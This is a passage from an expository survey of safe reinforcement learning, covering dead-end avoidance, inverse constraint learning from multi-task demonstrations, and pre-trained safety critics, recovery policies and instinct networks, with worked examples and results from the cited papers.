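This works because M_D can't be negative, so the cap is never higher than 1 − (P_D + F_D). Suppose an action leads to a dead-end 80% of the time and to a safe state otherwise. Its Q_D∗ is −0.8, so the agent may choose it at most 20% of the time. If the action instead spends that other 20% leading to a state where even the best policy fails half the time, Q_D∗ is −0.9 and the cap drops to 10%.

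### The secure random walk

The cap can restrict any exploration policy. In the simplest version, the secure random walk, the agent explores at random but chooses each action in proportion to its cap:

η(s, a) = [1 + Q_D(s, a)] / Σ [1 + Q_D(s, a′)]

where the sum runs over all actions a′. If every action has a Q_D of −1, the agent chooses uniformly. Q_D starts at zero, so the agent initially treats all actions as safe. It learns Q_D and the task's Q-function off-policy from the same steps.

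Once Q_D is accurate on the causeway, the robot steps forward or back with equal probability and never steps off. It then crosses in 110 steps on average, even though it has not yet learned where the goal is.

Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri tested the secure random walk in a game of this kind. Ordinary Q-learning with epsilon-greedy, Boltzmann (which favours actions with higher estimated values) or count-based exploration could need millions of episodes on bridges of 11 to 15 cells. With the secure random walk, Q-learning mastered a bridge of 25 cells in under 3,000 episodes. On the 11-cell bridge, it learned fastest when the agent explored on every step.

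Fatemi and colleagues also compared the walk with standard exploration methods on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must get past deadly drops and enemies to collect keys and treasure. According to Uber's *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, ordinary reinforcement learning usually fails to leave the first room. The game suits the method because a random player usually dies long before earning any points. Avoiding fatal moves gives the player more time to explore but doesn't help it find the key.

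The robot still has to learn Q_D from accidents. Ten causeway cells with two fatal actions each require at least twenty falls, and the drift can make the number much higher. Q-learning uses the highest value in the next state, so a step into a water cell gets a negative value only after all four of that cell's actions have negative values. If the current always carries the robot through the same five cells, and the robot updates each entry only when it takes that step, it needs 20 falls to give every action in those cells a negative value. The step off the causeway gets its first negative value on the 21st fall. Replaying stored steps could reduce this to four falls.

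A neural network also needs enough examples of dead-ends. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) reports policies that failed on larger versions of Spanner, a planning problem in which a worker on a one-way path must pick up enough spanners before reaching the nuts. When the researchers calculated the values exactly instead of estimating them from samples, the policy solved every test problem. They suspect the original training had sampled too few dead-ends.

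A secured agent would collect even fewer samples from dead-ends. However, Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri prove that the task's Q-function still converges if the agent doesn't keep visiting dead-ends, as long as the Q-table starts at zero and the agent keeps visiting every other state.

### Moderate risks and states with no safe action

The cap works best when an action is almost certain to be fatal. An action with a 10% chance of disaster can be chosen up to 90% of the time, and an agent that chose it that often would have a 61% chance of disaster within ten visits. The secure random walk chooses it less often than the cap allows, but almost as often as uniform exploration does. The table shows a state with one risky action and three safe ones.

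| Risk of the action | Cap | How often the walk chooses it | Risk per step, uniform exploration | Risk per step, secure random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 23% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 14% | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| 80% | 0.2 | 6% | 20% | 5% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

This is reasonable if a disaster only means restarting a game, but not if it means losing a robot.

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) replaces the average outcome in the cap with the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst tenth. If an action has a 10% chance of disaster, the worst tenth of its outcomes are all disasters, so its cap is 0. If the chance is 5%, half of them are disasters, so the cap is 0.5.

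Lower caps are also more likely to add up to less than 1. No policy can then satisfy them all, because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1. For example, if a storm gives each of the four actions a 90% chance of disaster, the caps are 0.1 each and add up to only 0.4. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri state that the secure random walk guarantees the security condition, but this holds only where the caps add up to at least 1. In the storm, the walk chooses each action with probability 0.25, which exceeds the cap.

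If the risks are 80%, 90%, 90% and 90%, the walk chooses the safest action only 40% of the time, for an average risk of 86%. Always choosing the safest would reduce this to 80%. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) proposes two objectives for such cases. If the penalty for failure is finite, like a wasted concert ticket, the agent should add it to its other costs. If the penalty is effectively infinite, as for climbers on Everest, the agent should first maximise its chance of reaching the goal, and only then compare costs.

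### Risk under perfect play

Q_D∗ assumes that the agent acts perfectly after the current step. On the causeway, a step forward has a value of 0 because a careful robot could still get across, even though a robot that keeps acting at random will probably fall in soon.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) defend this choice in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*. They give the example of a learner driver who keeps running off narrow roads and concludes that the roads are too dangerous to practise on. The learner could continue if an expert took over just before each accident. Their agent has a second policy trained only for safety, and the agent judges an action by the risk that remains if this policy takes over afterwards. They prove that this allows every behaviour that would be allowed if the agent judged risk by its main policy instead. The benefit depends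 on having a competent safety policy before exploration starts, and they train theirs on recorded safe and unsafe runs.

Zhang and colleagues do use discounting. In a deterministic system where every dead-end leads to failure within H steps, the lowest achievable discounted cost is 0 in a safe state and at least γᴴ⁻¹ in a dead-end, so a threshold can separate the two. With γ = 0.9 and H = 10, the lower bound for dead-ends is about 0.39. When outcomes are random, a threshold no longer reliably separates them, because a 39% chance of immediate failure has about the same discounted cost as certain failure on the tenth step.

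### Dead-ends in hospital records

In the 2021 medical paper, Fatemi and colleagues applied the idea to a setting where exploration was not an option. They used the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. The actions were 25 dose combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

They trained two networks on these records. The D-network learned Q_D, with a reward of −1 for death, and the R-network learned a matching value function with a reward of +1 for recovery. If every stay ends in death or recovery, the best chance of recovery is 1 minus the smallest chance of death, so two perfect networks would contain the same information. With limited data, the R-network served as a check on the D-network. They red-flagged a treatment if the D-network estimated the chance of death at 25% or more and the R-network estimated the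 chance of recovery at 75% or less.

More than 12% of the treatments given to patients 24 hours before they died had a red flag, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. Fatemi and colleagues concluded that these treatments reduced the patients' chances of survival. But a red flag shows only that the estimated risk is high, and for a very ill patient, the flagged treatment may still have been the best one available.

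Doctors also base their choice of treatment partly on signs that the records leave out. Suppose two equally large groups of patients look identical in the data. The first group has a 5% chance of dying with or without a drug. In the second group, the drug reduces the chance from 50% to 40%. Doctors recognise the sicker patients and give the drug to 90% of them, but to only 10% of the others. Of the patients who receive the drug, 36.5% die, compared with 9.5% of those who don't. A perfectly trained D-network would give the drug a red flag, although the drug never harms anyone and saves some of the sicker patients.

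Fatemi and colleagues argued that the patients who died were not inherently different from the survivors, because the two groups had very similar scores before the first flag. They found that the networks rated other available treatments as safer than those the doctors chose. Neither finding rules out differences missing from the records. The paper leaves the causal question to later work and reports no test at another hospital.

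Such records can show which combinations of condition and treatment tend to precede death, which may be enough for an early warning. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, points out that they can't show what would have happened under another treatment. They also can't establish that a patient was in a true dead-end, because an untried treatment might have worked.

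Killian and colleagues improved the warnings on a newer set of 6,188 patients, though they make no causal claims. The AUC rose from 0.66 with the original method to 0.79, and warnings came about ten hours earlier on average. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher risk score than one who survived. Most of its increase probably came from better estimates rather than from focusing on the worst outcomes. When death and survival are the only outcomes and the estimates are exact, that focus raises the risk scores but doesn't reorder patients. Adding a penalty against overrating rarely tried treatments alone raised the original method's AUC to 0.77.

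### A network that labelled every state unsafe

Removing the discount factor can cause a different failure. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose velocity was randomly disturbed. A network estimated the chance that a fixed controller would keep the robot from falling. Its training target was 0 for a fall and, for every other state, its own estimate for the next state.

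The network labelled every state unsafe. In a sample of states, 74.6% really were unsafe, but another 23.6% were safe and the network recognised none of them. (The rest were too close to the limit to classify.)

Fontanari and colleagues explain that failures were the only fixed values in the training, so nothing pulled the estimates away from 0. Assigning 0 to every state satisfies the training rule perfectly. Kolobov and colleagues noted the underlying problem in 2012: undiscounted updates can settle on several solutions if the agent can avoid the goal forever.

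The table in the secure random walk avoids this because its entries start at zero, meaning no danger, and only real accidents lower them. In a neural network, where penalties can spread to safe states, two inland cells might both drop to −0.3. If the robot walks back and forth between them, each cell's value is updated toward the other's, so both stay at −0.3. A discount factor of 0.9 would shrink the error to −0.04 after twenty updates. Reaching the goal would also correct it, because a good ending has a fixed value of 0, but under the bridge effect the agent almost never gets there.

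The Hopper result may have another cause. Even a tiny risk per step makes a fall almost certain eventually. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, the chance of falling is 5% over 500 steps and 99% over 50,000. Fontanari and colleagues counted a state as safe if the robot was likely to stay up for 500 steps, but they trained the network to estimate an undiscounted value, which has no time limit. Its estimates may therefore have been nearly correct for that target.

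Adding a target addresses both problems. A reach-avoid value function estimates the probability of reaching a target before failing. It equals 1 at the target, 0 at a failure, and the expected value of the next state everywhere else. If the robot is certain to reach one or the other eventually, only one function satisfies these conditions. When Fontanari and colleagues set the 50-metre mark as the target, almost all the false alarms disappeared.

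They then used the function to switch from a faster controller to a cautious backup whenever the estimated chance of success fell below 99%. At the level of disturbance used in training, this raised the average number of successful runs from 90.8 to 97.2 out of 100. The result probably fell short of 99% because the faster controller led the robot into states unlike those in the training data.

A target also makes the function harder to reuse. If the goal moves, the probabilities change, and a safe cell has a value of 0 if the robot can't reach the new goal from it. A safety prior for many tasks needs a target that suits all of them, such as an inland cell where the robot can stay dry indefinitely. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly uses the value of arriving safely at a "base set" of states. It also defines a discounted version, which gives earlier arrivals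 a higher value. The discounted value is no longer a probability, but it is above zero in the same states as the undiscounted one, so it still identifies every state from which the policy has some chance of reaching the base set safely.

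## Learning shared prohibitions from demonstrations of many tasks

Inverse constraint learning infers safety rules from demonstrations in which nothing goes wrong, whereas the methods so far learn from bad outcomes, mostly the agent's own accidents. If an expert passes up an easy way to earn more reward, the method infers that some rule probably forbids it. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to several tasks that share safety rules. For example, a kitchen robot shouldn't break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

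### What a careful expert leaves undone

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) proposed an earlier version of the idea in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. They assume the demonstrator takes the best path the rules allow, as measured by an objective the learner knows. Any better path to the same goal must then break a rule, or the demonstrator would have taken it.

They illustrate this on a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstration, more than 33 million sets of cells could be the forbidden one. Four demonstrations show that the cells they cross are safe, which leaves 256 possible sets. Ruling out every set that would have allowed a better path than the one demonstrated reduces these to three. The learner then knows that six cells are unsafe and that at least one of two others is, but no further task could show whether it is one, the other or both.

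Chou and colleagues also prove that, from such demonstrations, the learner can be certain only about an outer layer of the forbidden region, no thicker than the distance the robot covers in one step. Any path that goes deeper also crosses this layer, which is enough to explain why the demonstrator avoided that path. The learner can infer even less from straight demonstrations if the demonstrator is minimizing path length, because no shorter path exists.

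### A game between a constraint and several policies

Sampling all the higher-reward paths is impractical for a robot with many joints and a thousand steps per episode, so Kim and colleagues use reinforcement learning to find the tempting behaviour. In their game, one player picks a constraint c, a function that assigns a cost to each state and action. The other players are policies, one for each task, each trained to maximize reward under that constraint.

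Write J(π, f) for the expected total of f over an episode under policy π. With K tasks, the constraint player chooses c to maximise

Σ [ J(πₖ, c) − J(πₖᴱ, c) ]

where the sum runs over the tasks and πₖᴱ is the expert's policy for task k. Each learner maximises J(πₖ, rₖ), its own task's reward, subject to J(πₖ, c) ≤ 0. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Start with any candidate constraint that all the experts satisfy.
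2. For each task, train a policy to maximise reward within the constraint, using a growing penalty like that of PPO-Lagrangian.
3. Choose a new constraint that costs the learners as much as possible compared with the experts, counting the learners from every round so far.
4. Repeat, and keep the constraint that does best on held-out data.

In practice, step 3 trains a neural network to tell the states the learners visited from those the experts visited. Policies that avoid the plates produce no new data about them, so keeping the earlier learners prevents the kind of forgetting that affects deep Q-networks.

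Kim and colleagues prove that, for a single task and with enough rounds, at least one of the constraints leads to a policy that earns no less reward than the expert and is almost as safe. The expert must be safe but need not be optimal. The guarantee covers only that policy on that task, so the constraint may still be wrong about states the task doesn't involve.

### Why one task forbids too much

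Suppose a kitchen floor has three rows of three tiles, with a stack of plates on the middle tile. A robot has to go from the left end of the middle row to the right end. The direct route takes two steps but goes through the plates. The expert walks around them in four steps, along the bottom row.

The detour through the top row is as short as the one the expert took, but the expert never used it. A learner that acts with some randomness will use both detours, so the constraint player can also distinguish it from the expert by its visits to the top row. The resulting constraint forbids four tiles, three of which are harmless, and would make a new task that sends the robot to the top row impossible.

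Kim and colleagues attribute this over-caution to gaps in what the demonstrations cover, which they fill with demonstrations of other tasks. In a second task, the robot must cross the top row from left to right, and the expert walks straight along it. Together, the two experts have used every tile except the one with the plates.

### How many tasks are enough

Kim and colleagues give a strong condition under which demonstrations determine the true constraint exactly, apart from its scale. They represent each policy by how often it visits each state-action pair, so a policy is a point in a space with one dimension per pair. The constraint corresponds to a flat boundary in this space between safe and unsafe policies. Determining the boundary takes one expert policy per dimension, just as determining a line in a plane takes two points. A kitchen with nine tiles and four actions therefore needs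 36 expert policies.

These policies must all be optimal, and none may be a mixture of the others. Each expert must also give up some reward to obey the constraint, because an expert whose best route is already safe provides no point on the boundary. Few real collections of demonstrations would meet these requirements.

The weaker condition assumes that the demonstrated tasks and future tasks are drawn at random from the same distribution. With enough demonstrated tasks, the learned constraint leads to policies that are, on average, nearly as safe and successful as the experts. The number of tasks needed grows with the square of the episode length but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

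The theorem explains why more tasks help, but the task counts it gives are too large to use for planning. In the kitchen, any subset of the nine tiles could be forbidden, which gives 512 candidates. With ten-step episodes, the formula in the proof requires about 200,000 tasks to estimate every candidate's score to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The guarantee is also only an average over tasks, so it doesn't rule out rare disasters. For example, the robot could still get burned if one task in a hundred takes it past a hot stove that no demonstration went near.

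### An ant with two limits and a maze with ten goals

Kim and colleagues first tested the single-task method on a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which earns reward for moving in one direction. In one test the expert kept below a speed limit, and in another it stayed on one side of a diagonal line. The learned limits converged to the true ones, and the policies matched the experts in both reward and safety. These limits were easy to recover because the learner was given their form, a linear function of speed or position. When the researchers added noise to the expert's actions, the method no longer found the exact limits, but its policies earned more reward than the noisy expert and were just as safe.

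They also compared their method with an adapted version of Chou's. After ten rounds of the game, their error was 0.006 for the speed limit and practically zero for the position limit, compared with 0.246 and 0.311 for Chou's method. But Chou's method estimates the constraint only once, and after one round their own error for the speed limit was 0.249. Most of the improvement on the speed limit therefore seems to come from repeating the game.

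The multi-task test put the ant in a maze whose walls it could walk through at a cost of 1 per step. The ten tasks had different goals, all in the rightmost column. The learner saw expert demonstrations for each task but never received the true cost of the walls. Within one round, its policies matched the experts' reward and safety on all ten tasks, and over further rounds the learned constraint came to resemble the maze's walls.

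A network trained on only one task predicted walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Kim and colleagues also trained ten networks, one per task, and combined their outputs by taking the average or the maximum. Neither method produced a usable map, but the network trained on the pooled data did.

The reported rewards and violations all come from the ten tasks with demonstrations. The recovered map suggests that the constraint would also work for new goals in the same maze, but the experiment did not test it on any.

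### Pooling the data or counting votes

The two kitchen tasks show why the average and the maximum fail. In the table, 1 means the constraint forbids the tile, and 0 means the tile is allowed.

| Tiles | Task 1 alone | Task 2 alone | Average | Maximum | Minimum | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top row (three tiles) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The other five tiles | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

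Taking the maximum forbids every tile in the kitchen, because each one is missing from at least one expert's route. Taking the average ranks the plates highest, but the gap between them and a harmless tile that only one expert uses shrinks as tasks are added. With ten tasks, that tile scores 0.9 and the plates score 1.

The minimum, which forbids a tile only if every task does, gives the right answer here. Kim and colleagues don't report trying it, so their experiment is evidence against only two ways of voting. The minimum can fail with neural networks, though. If neither the expert nor the learner in some task ever goes near a wall, that task's network can output anything there, and a single "safe" output would remove the wall from the combined map.

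Pooling avoids this because a task without data about a place has no influence there. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, give the formula for an ideal pooled classifier. The cost of a state s is

c(s) = log [ ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s) ]

where ρ_L is how often the learners visit the state and ρ_E is how often the experts do, added up over all tasks. The cost is infinite where no expert ever goes. It's near zero where both go equally often. If the learners cross the plates a thousand times and an expert stumbles over them once, the cost is still 6.9, so one mistake doesn't clear a dangerous tile.

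The domain prior has the same problem as the average, so it discouraged the delivery robot from entering a room that was the goal in half of its tasks. A pooled rule would have allowed the action because the robot rightly entered the room in those tasks. Taking the lowest undesirability would also allow it, but a rule that weighted each task by how often the agent had tried the action would also ignore table entries that are still zero because the agent never tried the action.

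Q-functions have one advantage over demonstrations, which show only the route the expert chose. A Q-function also shows how much worse the alternatives were. In the first kitchen task, an accurate Q-function gives both detours the same value, so the top row has an undesirability of 0 even though the expert never went there. The domain prior should therefore need fewer tasks to tell a harmless detour from a dangerous shortcut, provided the agent has explored both.

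### When the expert has other reasons

Inverse constraint learning treats any behavior the reward doesn't explain as evidence of a constraint. If a cook avoids one corner of the kitchen because it's draughty, the corner will look dangerous. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, describe this problem for robot demonstrations in which the expert is assumed to follow a known controller and depart from it only for safety. If the expert departs from it for other reasons, the learned constraint becomes too cautious.

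Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to infer the experts' preferences together with their shared constraint. They test the method on a small grid with water, where one expert likes walking on grass and the other on rocks. The algorithm sorts 20 unlabelled paths into groups with similar preferences. It then looks for cells that no expert visited and forbids those whose removal makes the observed paths much more likely. An unvisited cell is much stronger evidence of a rule if it lies on an attractive route than if it is in a remote corner.

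The algorithm found about 95% of the water cells, but about 13% of the cells it forbade were dry cells that neither expert had visited. Separating the two kinds of expert made little difference to safety. When Shah and colleagues treated all 20 paths as coming from one kind of expert, the algorithm still found 94% of the water, and 14% of the cells it forbade were dry. Both experts had the same start and goal, so knowing their preferences did little to make up for the cells they hadn't visited.

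Pooling can go wrong if the learner doesn't know the tasks' rewards. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) study people who have different goals but the same idea of safety, and who compare pairs of behaviours. A single reward model trained on all the comparisons learned to rank safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour. But when one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the model also learned that group's goal. In one test, most of the data favoured standing still, and that preference is a poor guide for a robot whose new task is to run.

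Kim and colleagues avoid this by comparing each expert with a learner that pursues the same reward, so the goal largely cancels out. Lin and Brown train a set of skills that reflect different people's preferences, then let a higher-level policy choose among them for a new task. All the skills avoid unsafe behaviour, so combinations of them mostly do too. With the unbalanced data, this method's average results changed by less than 0.02 on a scale where 1 is the reward of an agent that knows the safety rule. The pooled reward model's results fell by at least 0.1.

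### Rules that include dead-ends

A safe expert avoids both failures and the dead ends that lead to them. Qadri and colleagues prove that an ideal inverse constraint learner therefore learns to forbid both. Control engineers call the combined set the backward reachable tube. On the island, this method would forbid the steep slope because no expert would step on it, even though the slope carries no penalty in the domain prior.

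They tested this with a simulated car that had to drive around a round obstacle, using about 200 combinations of start and goal. For an agile car, the learned region closely matched the obstacle. For a car that steered and braked poorly, it also included positions from which the car could no longer turn away in time.

The learned rule therefore depends on the body of the robot that gave the demonstrations. Rules learned from the clumsy car would keep the agile one away from places where it could drive safely. Qadri and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, learning a separate constraint for each kind of vehicle and taking the minimum, which would leave roughly the obstacle that every vehicle has to avoid.

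### What each method needs

| | Domain prior | Multi-task inverse constraint learning |
|---|---|---|
| Input from each earlier task | a nearly optimal Q-function | safe demonstrations and the reward function |
| Source of evidence | low values of bad actions | tempting behaviour that experts avoid |
| Number of tasks in the tests | 3 or 4 | 10 in the maze, about 200 for the car |
| Main computation | a few lookups per step | training a policy for every task in every round |
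| Delayed harm | can miss it | includes dead-ends |

Learning from demonstrations lets the agent avoid the accidents it would have while solving the earlier tasks itself, but someone has to perform those tasks safely and write down their rewards. According to Kim and colleagues, a method by Lindner and others works without the rewards by treating all unseen behaviour as unsafe and allowing only mixtures of the demonstrated policies. In the kitchen, a robot using this method could repeat either expert's route but not plan a new one.

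The choice of tasks matters as well as their number. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), the algorithm chooses the start and goal of each new demonstration based on its remaining uncertainty about the constraints. It recovered them more accurately this way than from randomly chosen demonstrations.

The game can also cause harm itself. To discover what the expert avoided, the learners have to try it, and in the kitchen an unconstrained learner would walk through the plates. This is acceptable in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) removes this step by fitting a model of the robot's movements to the safe demonstrations. The method uses the model to simulate nearby behaviour that would earn more reward,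 and treats that behaviour as evidence of what the rule forbids. In simulated robot tasks, it produced safer policies than earlier methods that learned from fixed datasets, even though their datasets could include unsafe behaviour and its own did not.

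## Priors trained in advance: safety critics, instincts and cautious policies

A simulator in which learners can walk through the plates can be used to train an agent as well as to interpret demonstrations. The agent can have accidents there, or in a laboratory under supervision, and keep what it learned when it moves to a place where accidents matter. Some agents keep only an estimate of risk, while others keep a second policy that can override the one they are learning.

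### A critic that predicts failure

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a safety critic, a Q-function that estimates the probability of a future failure after a given action. The designer supplies only a label I(s), which is 1 if the robot has fallen over or dropped its object and 0 otherwise. The critic learns from these labels with an equation much like the one for ordinary Q-values:

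Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ_safe E[Q_safe(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the action the policy takes in the next state, and the discount γ_safe limits how far back a failure counts. In a new task, the agent discards every action whose estimate exceeds a threshold ε. With γ_safe at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, the estimate for an action that leads to certain failure 22 steps later falls just below the threshold, so the agent doesn't discard it.

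This critic assumes that the agent follows its actual policy after the current action, whereas a dead-end value function assumes perfect play. On the island, a step east along the shore leads to another cell beside the water. If the robot acts at random from there, it has a 25% chance of falling in on the next step, so the step east scores at least 0.2. A threshold of 0.1 would block the robot's best route. If the robot filters its actions in the next cell too, it never steps south into the water, so the step east scores 0.

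Srinivasan's critic trains only on recent episodes in which the agent filtered its actions. Older data would include the agent's early random behaviour and make cautious actions look dangerous, so the critic can't learn from an arbitrary log of accidents. The task networks, however, learn off-policy from the whole replay buffer. During the critic's pre-training, the agent prefers actions with an estimated risk just below the filter's threshold, because they reveal the most about where the boundary between safe and unsafe actions lies.

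In the new task, the agent samples several actions from its policy, drops the risky ones and picks from the rest. If all are risky, it takes the least risky one. A penalty also trains the policy to propose fewer risky actions.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted probability of failure stays at or below ε throughout the new task, under four assumptions:

- The critic is exact for every state and action the agent has experienced.
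- Any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above ε.
- Every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state.
- The pre-training data cover the states and actions that come up in the new task.

Even then, the discounting makes the bound weaker than it looks. If a robot has a 1.2% chance of falling at each step and γ_safe is 0.9, its discounted failure probability is just under 0.1, but its chance of falling within 100 steps is about 70%.

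The tests used three simulations. In a flat world with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in about 1% of the time while learning. A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second learned to run at 0.4 and fell about 5% of the time. With the same practice, a robot trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy method for continuous actions, fell about three times as often. A robot hand turning a cube dropped it less often than with any rival method, though plain SAC turned the cube better. The threshold ε also controlled how much risk the agent took. When its movements were noisy, the agent went between the lava pits with ε at 0.2 and took the long way round with ε at 0.05.

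### Handing over to a recovery policy

A filter can only choose among the actions the task policy proposes, and near a hazard those may all be bad. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) uses the same kind of critic but adds a recovery policy trained only to reduce the estimated risk. When the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

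Both the critic and the recovery policy are first trained on recorded accidents. For the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent at various points and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. The recordings don't need to show how to complete any task, so accidents from other tasks in the same environment would also work.

The handover complicates the task policy's training, because the robot didn't take the action the task policy proposed. Suppose the task policy proposes south on the shoreline cell and the recovery policy steps north. The agent records for the task policy that "south" led to the cell to the north. The task policy learns that proposing south wastes time and tries something else. In the tests, the agent rarely completed the task without this relabelling. The drawback is that the task policy's data show south only as a slow route to the north. If a designer later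 removed the recovery policy, only the task policy's preference for faster routes would keep the robot out of the water.

The researchers measured successes per violation. In six simulated tasks with ten runs each, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. The other methods included Srinivasan's filter, and all those that used a critic started with the same pre-trained one, so the advantage came from how the agent used the critic. On a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles, Recovery RL's score was three times higher over three runs.

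In further tests on one task, pulling a block out from among others, most of the benefit came from pre-training. Performance fell sharply without it, but much less when the critic and the recovery policy were frozen afterwards. A thousand recorded steps were enough for pre-training, although the main experiment used 20,000. Thananjeyan and colleagues also found that in most tasks the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The critic had usually detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy couldn't bring the robot back to safety.

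### Instincts that blend with the policy

Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, replace the all-or-nothing handover with a mixture. They compare their method to inborn behaviour in animals, such as the way rats avoid a compound in the urine of carnivores without having to learn it. An instinct network observes the state and the action a_P that the policy proposes, then outputs an action of its own, a_I, and a number m between 0 and 1. The robot executes

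a = m a_P + (1 − m) a_I

If the policy proposes moving forward at 0.1, the instinct proposes moving back at 0.1, and m is 0.2, the robot moves back at 0.06. Mixing can combine two safe actions into an unsafe one, which a switch would avoid. If one network steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, an even mixture drives the robot straight into it. The instinct can learn to prevent this because it receives the proposed action before it sets m.

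Training takes two phases. A policy first learns to reach a goal with no hazards present. Grbic and Risi then freeze it, add hazards, and train the instinct with the reward

r_I = (1 − hH) m r D

where h is 1 in a hazard and 0 elsewhere, and r is the robot's progress towards the goal. They set H to 100 and D to 15. For a step that brings the robot 0.01 closer to the goal while the policy has full control, the instinct earns 0.15 on safe ground and −14.85 in a hazard. The factor m discourages the instinct from interfering needlessly.

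The formula also has odd consequences. An instinct in full control earns 0 even if the robot is standing in a hazard. And because r is negative when the robot moves away from the goal, the instinct earns +14.85 if the policy has full control and moves the robot 0.01 away from the goal inside a hazard.

The instinct nevertheless worked in the tests. Grbic and Risi trained it in Safety Gym on a goal-reaching task with 24 hazards, then combined it with a new, randomly initialised policy on two other tasks. On the button-pressing task, the robot had a median of 608 collisions over a training run of about 64,500 episodes, or roughly one per hundred episodes. It moved more carefully than the unprotected robots and earned slightly less reward. On the box-pushing task, it avoided the hazards almost completely and earned a similar reward to the others.

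A policy trained on the goal task without an instinct also had fewer collisions than one starting from scratch, but its collisions surged at the start of the box-pushing task. Its earlier training in avoiding hazards didn't protect it from the random actions it took to learn the new task.

### A guide that has never seen the task

The instinct learned alongside a policy that had a particular goal. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) pre-trains a safe guide without one. The guide receives safety costs and, in place of a task reward, a pseudo-reward for the distance it moves on each step. This encourages it to cover ground while staying within its cost budget.

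A student then learns the real task. The student controls each episode until the first step with a cost, after which the guide takes over until the episode ends. The student also earns a bonus for actions the guide would likely take. The weight of this bonus grows when the student exceeds its cost budget and shrinks as the student becomes safer.

This handover makes sense if the budget allows a few minor violations per episode. It would be useless on the island, because the agent's first violation would be drowning.

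Yang and colleagues prove that any policy that is safe in the training environment is also safe in the new one if the available actions are the same, the new budget is at least as large as the old one, and the information the guide receives determines the expected cost of its actions in the same way in both environments. The proof relies mostly on the last condition, which amounts to assuming that the dangers behave identically. Given that assumption, the theorem follows in one line.

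In three Safety Gym tasks with ten runs each, the student and guide together stayed within the budget throughout training. Only one rival method did the same, and it had access to an expert that already knew the task. Agents that just continued training a pre-trained policy were no safer for it. When the guide collected all the data, training was safe but the student never learned a safe optimal policy, and when the student collected all of it, it broke the budget early on. These results exclude the guide's violations during pre-training, which Yang and colleagues justify by noting that one guide can serve many tasks.

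### Aiming for no mistakes at all

In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) required an agent to learn to reach any goal position without a single failure, which is a stricter target than a budget. In both systems they used, random actions, or even no action, soon cause a failure: a cart balancing a pole, and a simulated drone that had to stay level and within a box.

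One approach first trains a safety policy in simulation, starting it from every kind of situation. Its critics predict how many steps it would need to return to a calm state, such as a nearly upright and motionless pole, and how close it would come to a limit on the way. The critics estimate a range of outcomes, and the agent uses the average of the worst 10%.

A new policy then learns to reach goals. For the cart, the safety policy takes over when its estimated return time exceeds 70 steps or when it predicts that the cart will come too close to a limit. It hands control back once the estimated return time after the goal policy's next action is below 30 steps. The gap between these thresholds keeps the two policies from swapping control too easily.

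Over 500,000 steps, the cart made at most 27 mistakes in any of 12 runs. It reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for a standard method that ignored safety, partly because the safety policy kept the cart away from some goals very close to the end of the track. The drone made at most 7 mistakes in any of nine runs of a million steps and reached almost as many goals as the standard method. Some runs had no mistakes.

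Setting both thresholds to 30 steps eliminated the cart's mistakes, but the cart then reached very few goals. Setting both to 70 led to many failures. For the drone, however, equal thresholds were the safest, so a designer can't simply copy the settings from one robot to another.

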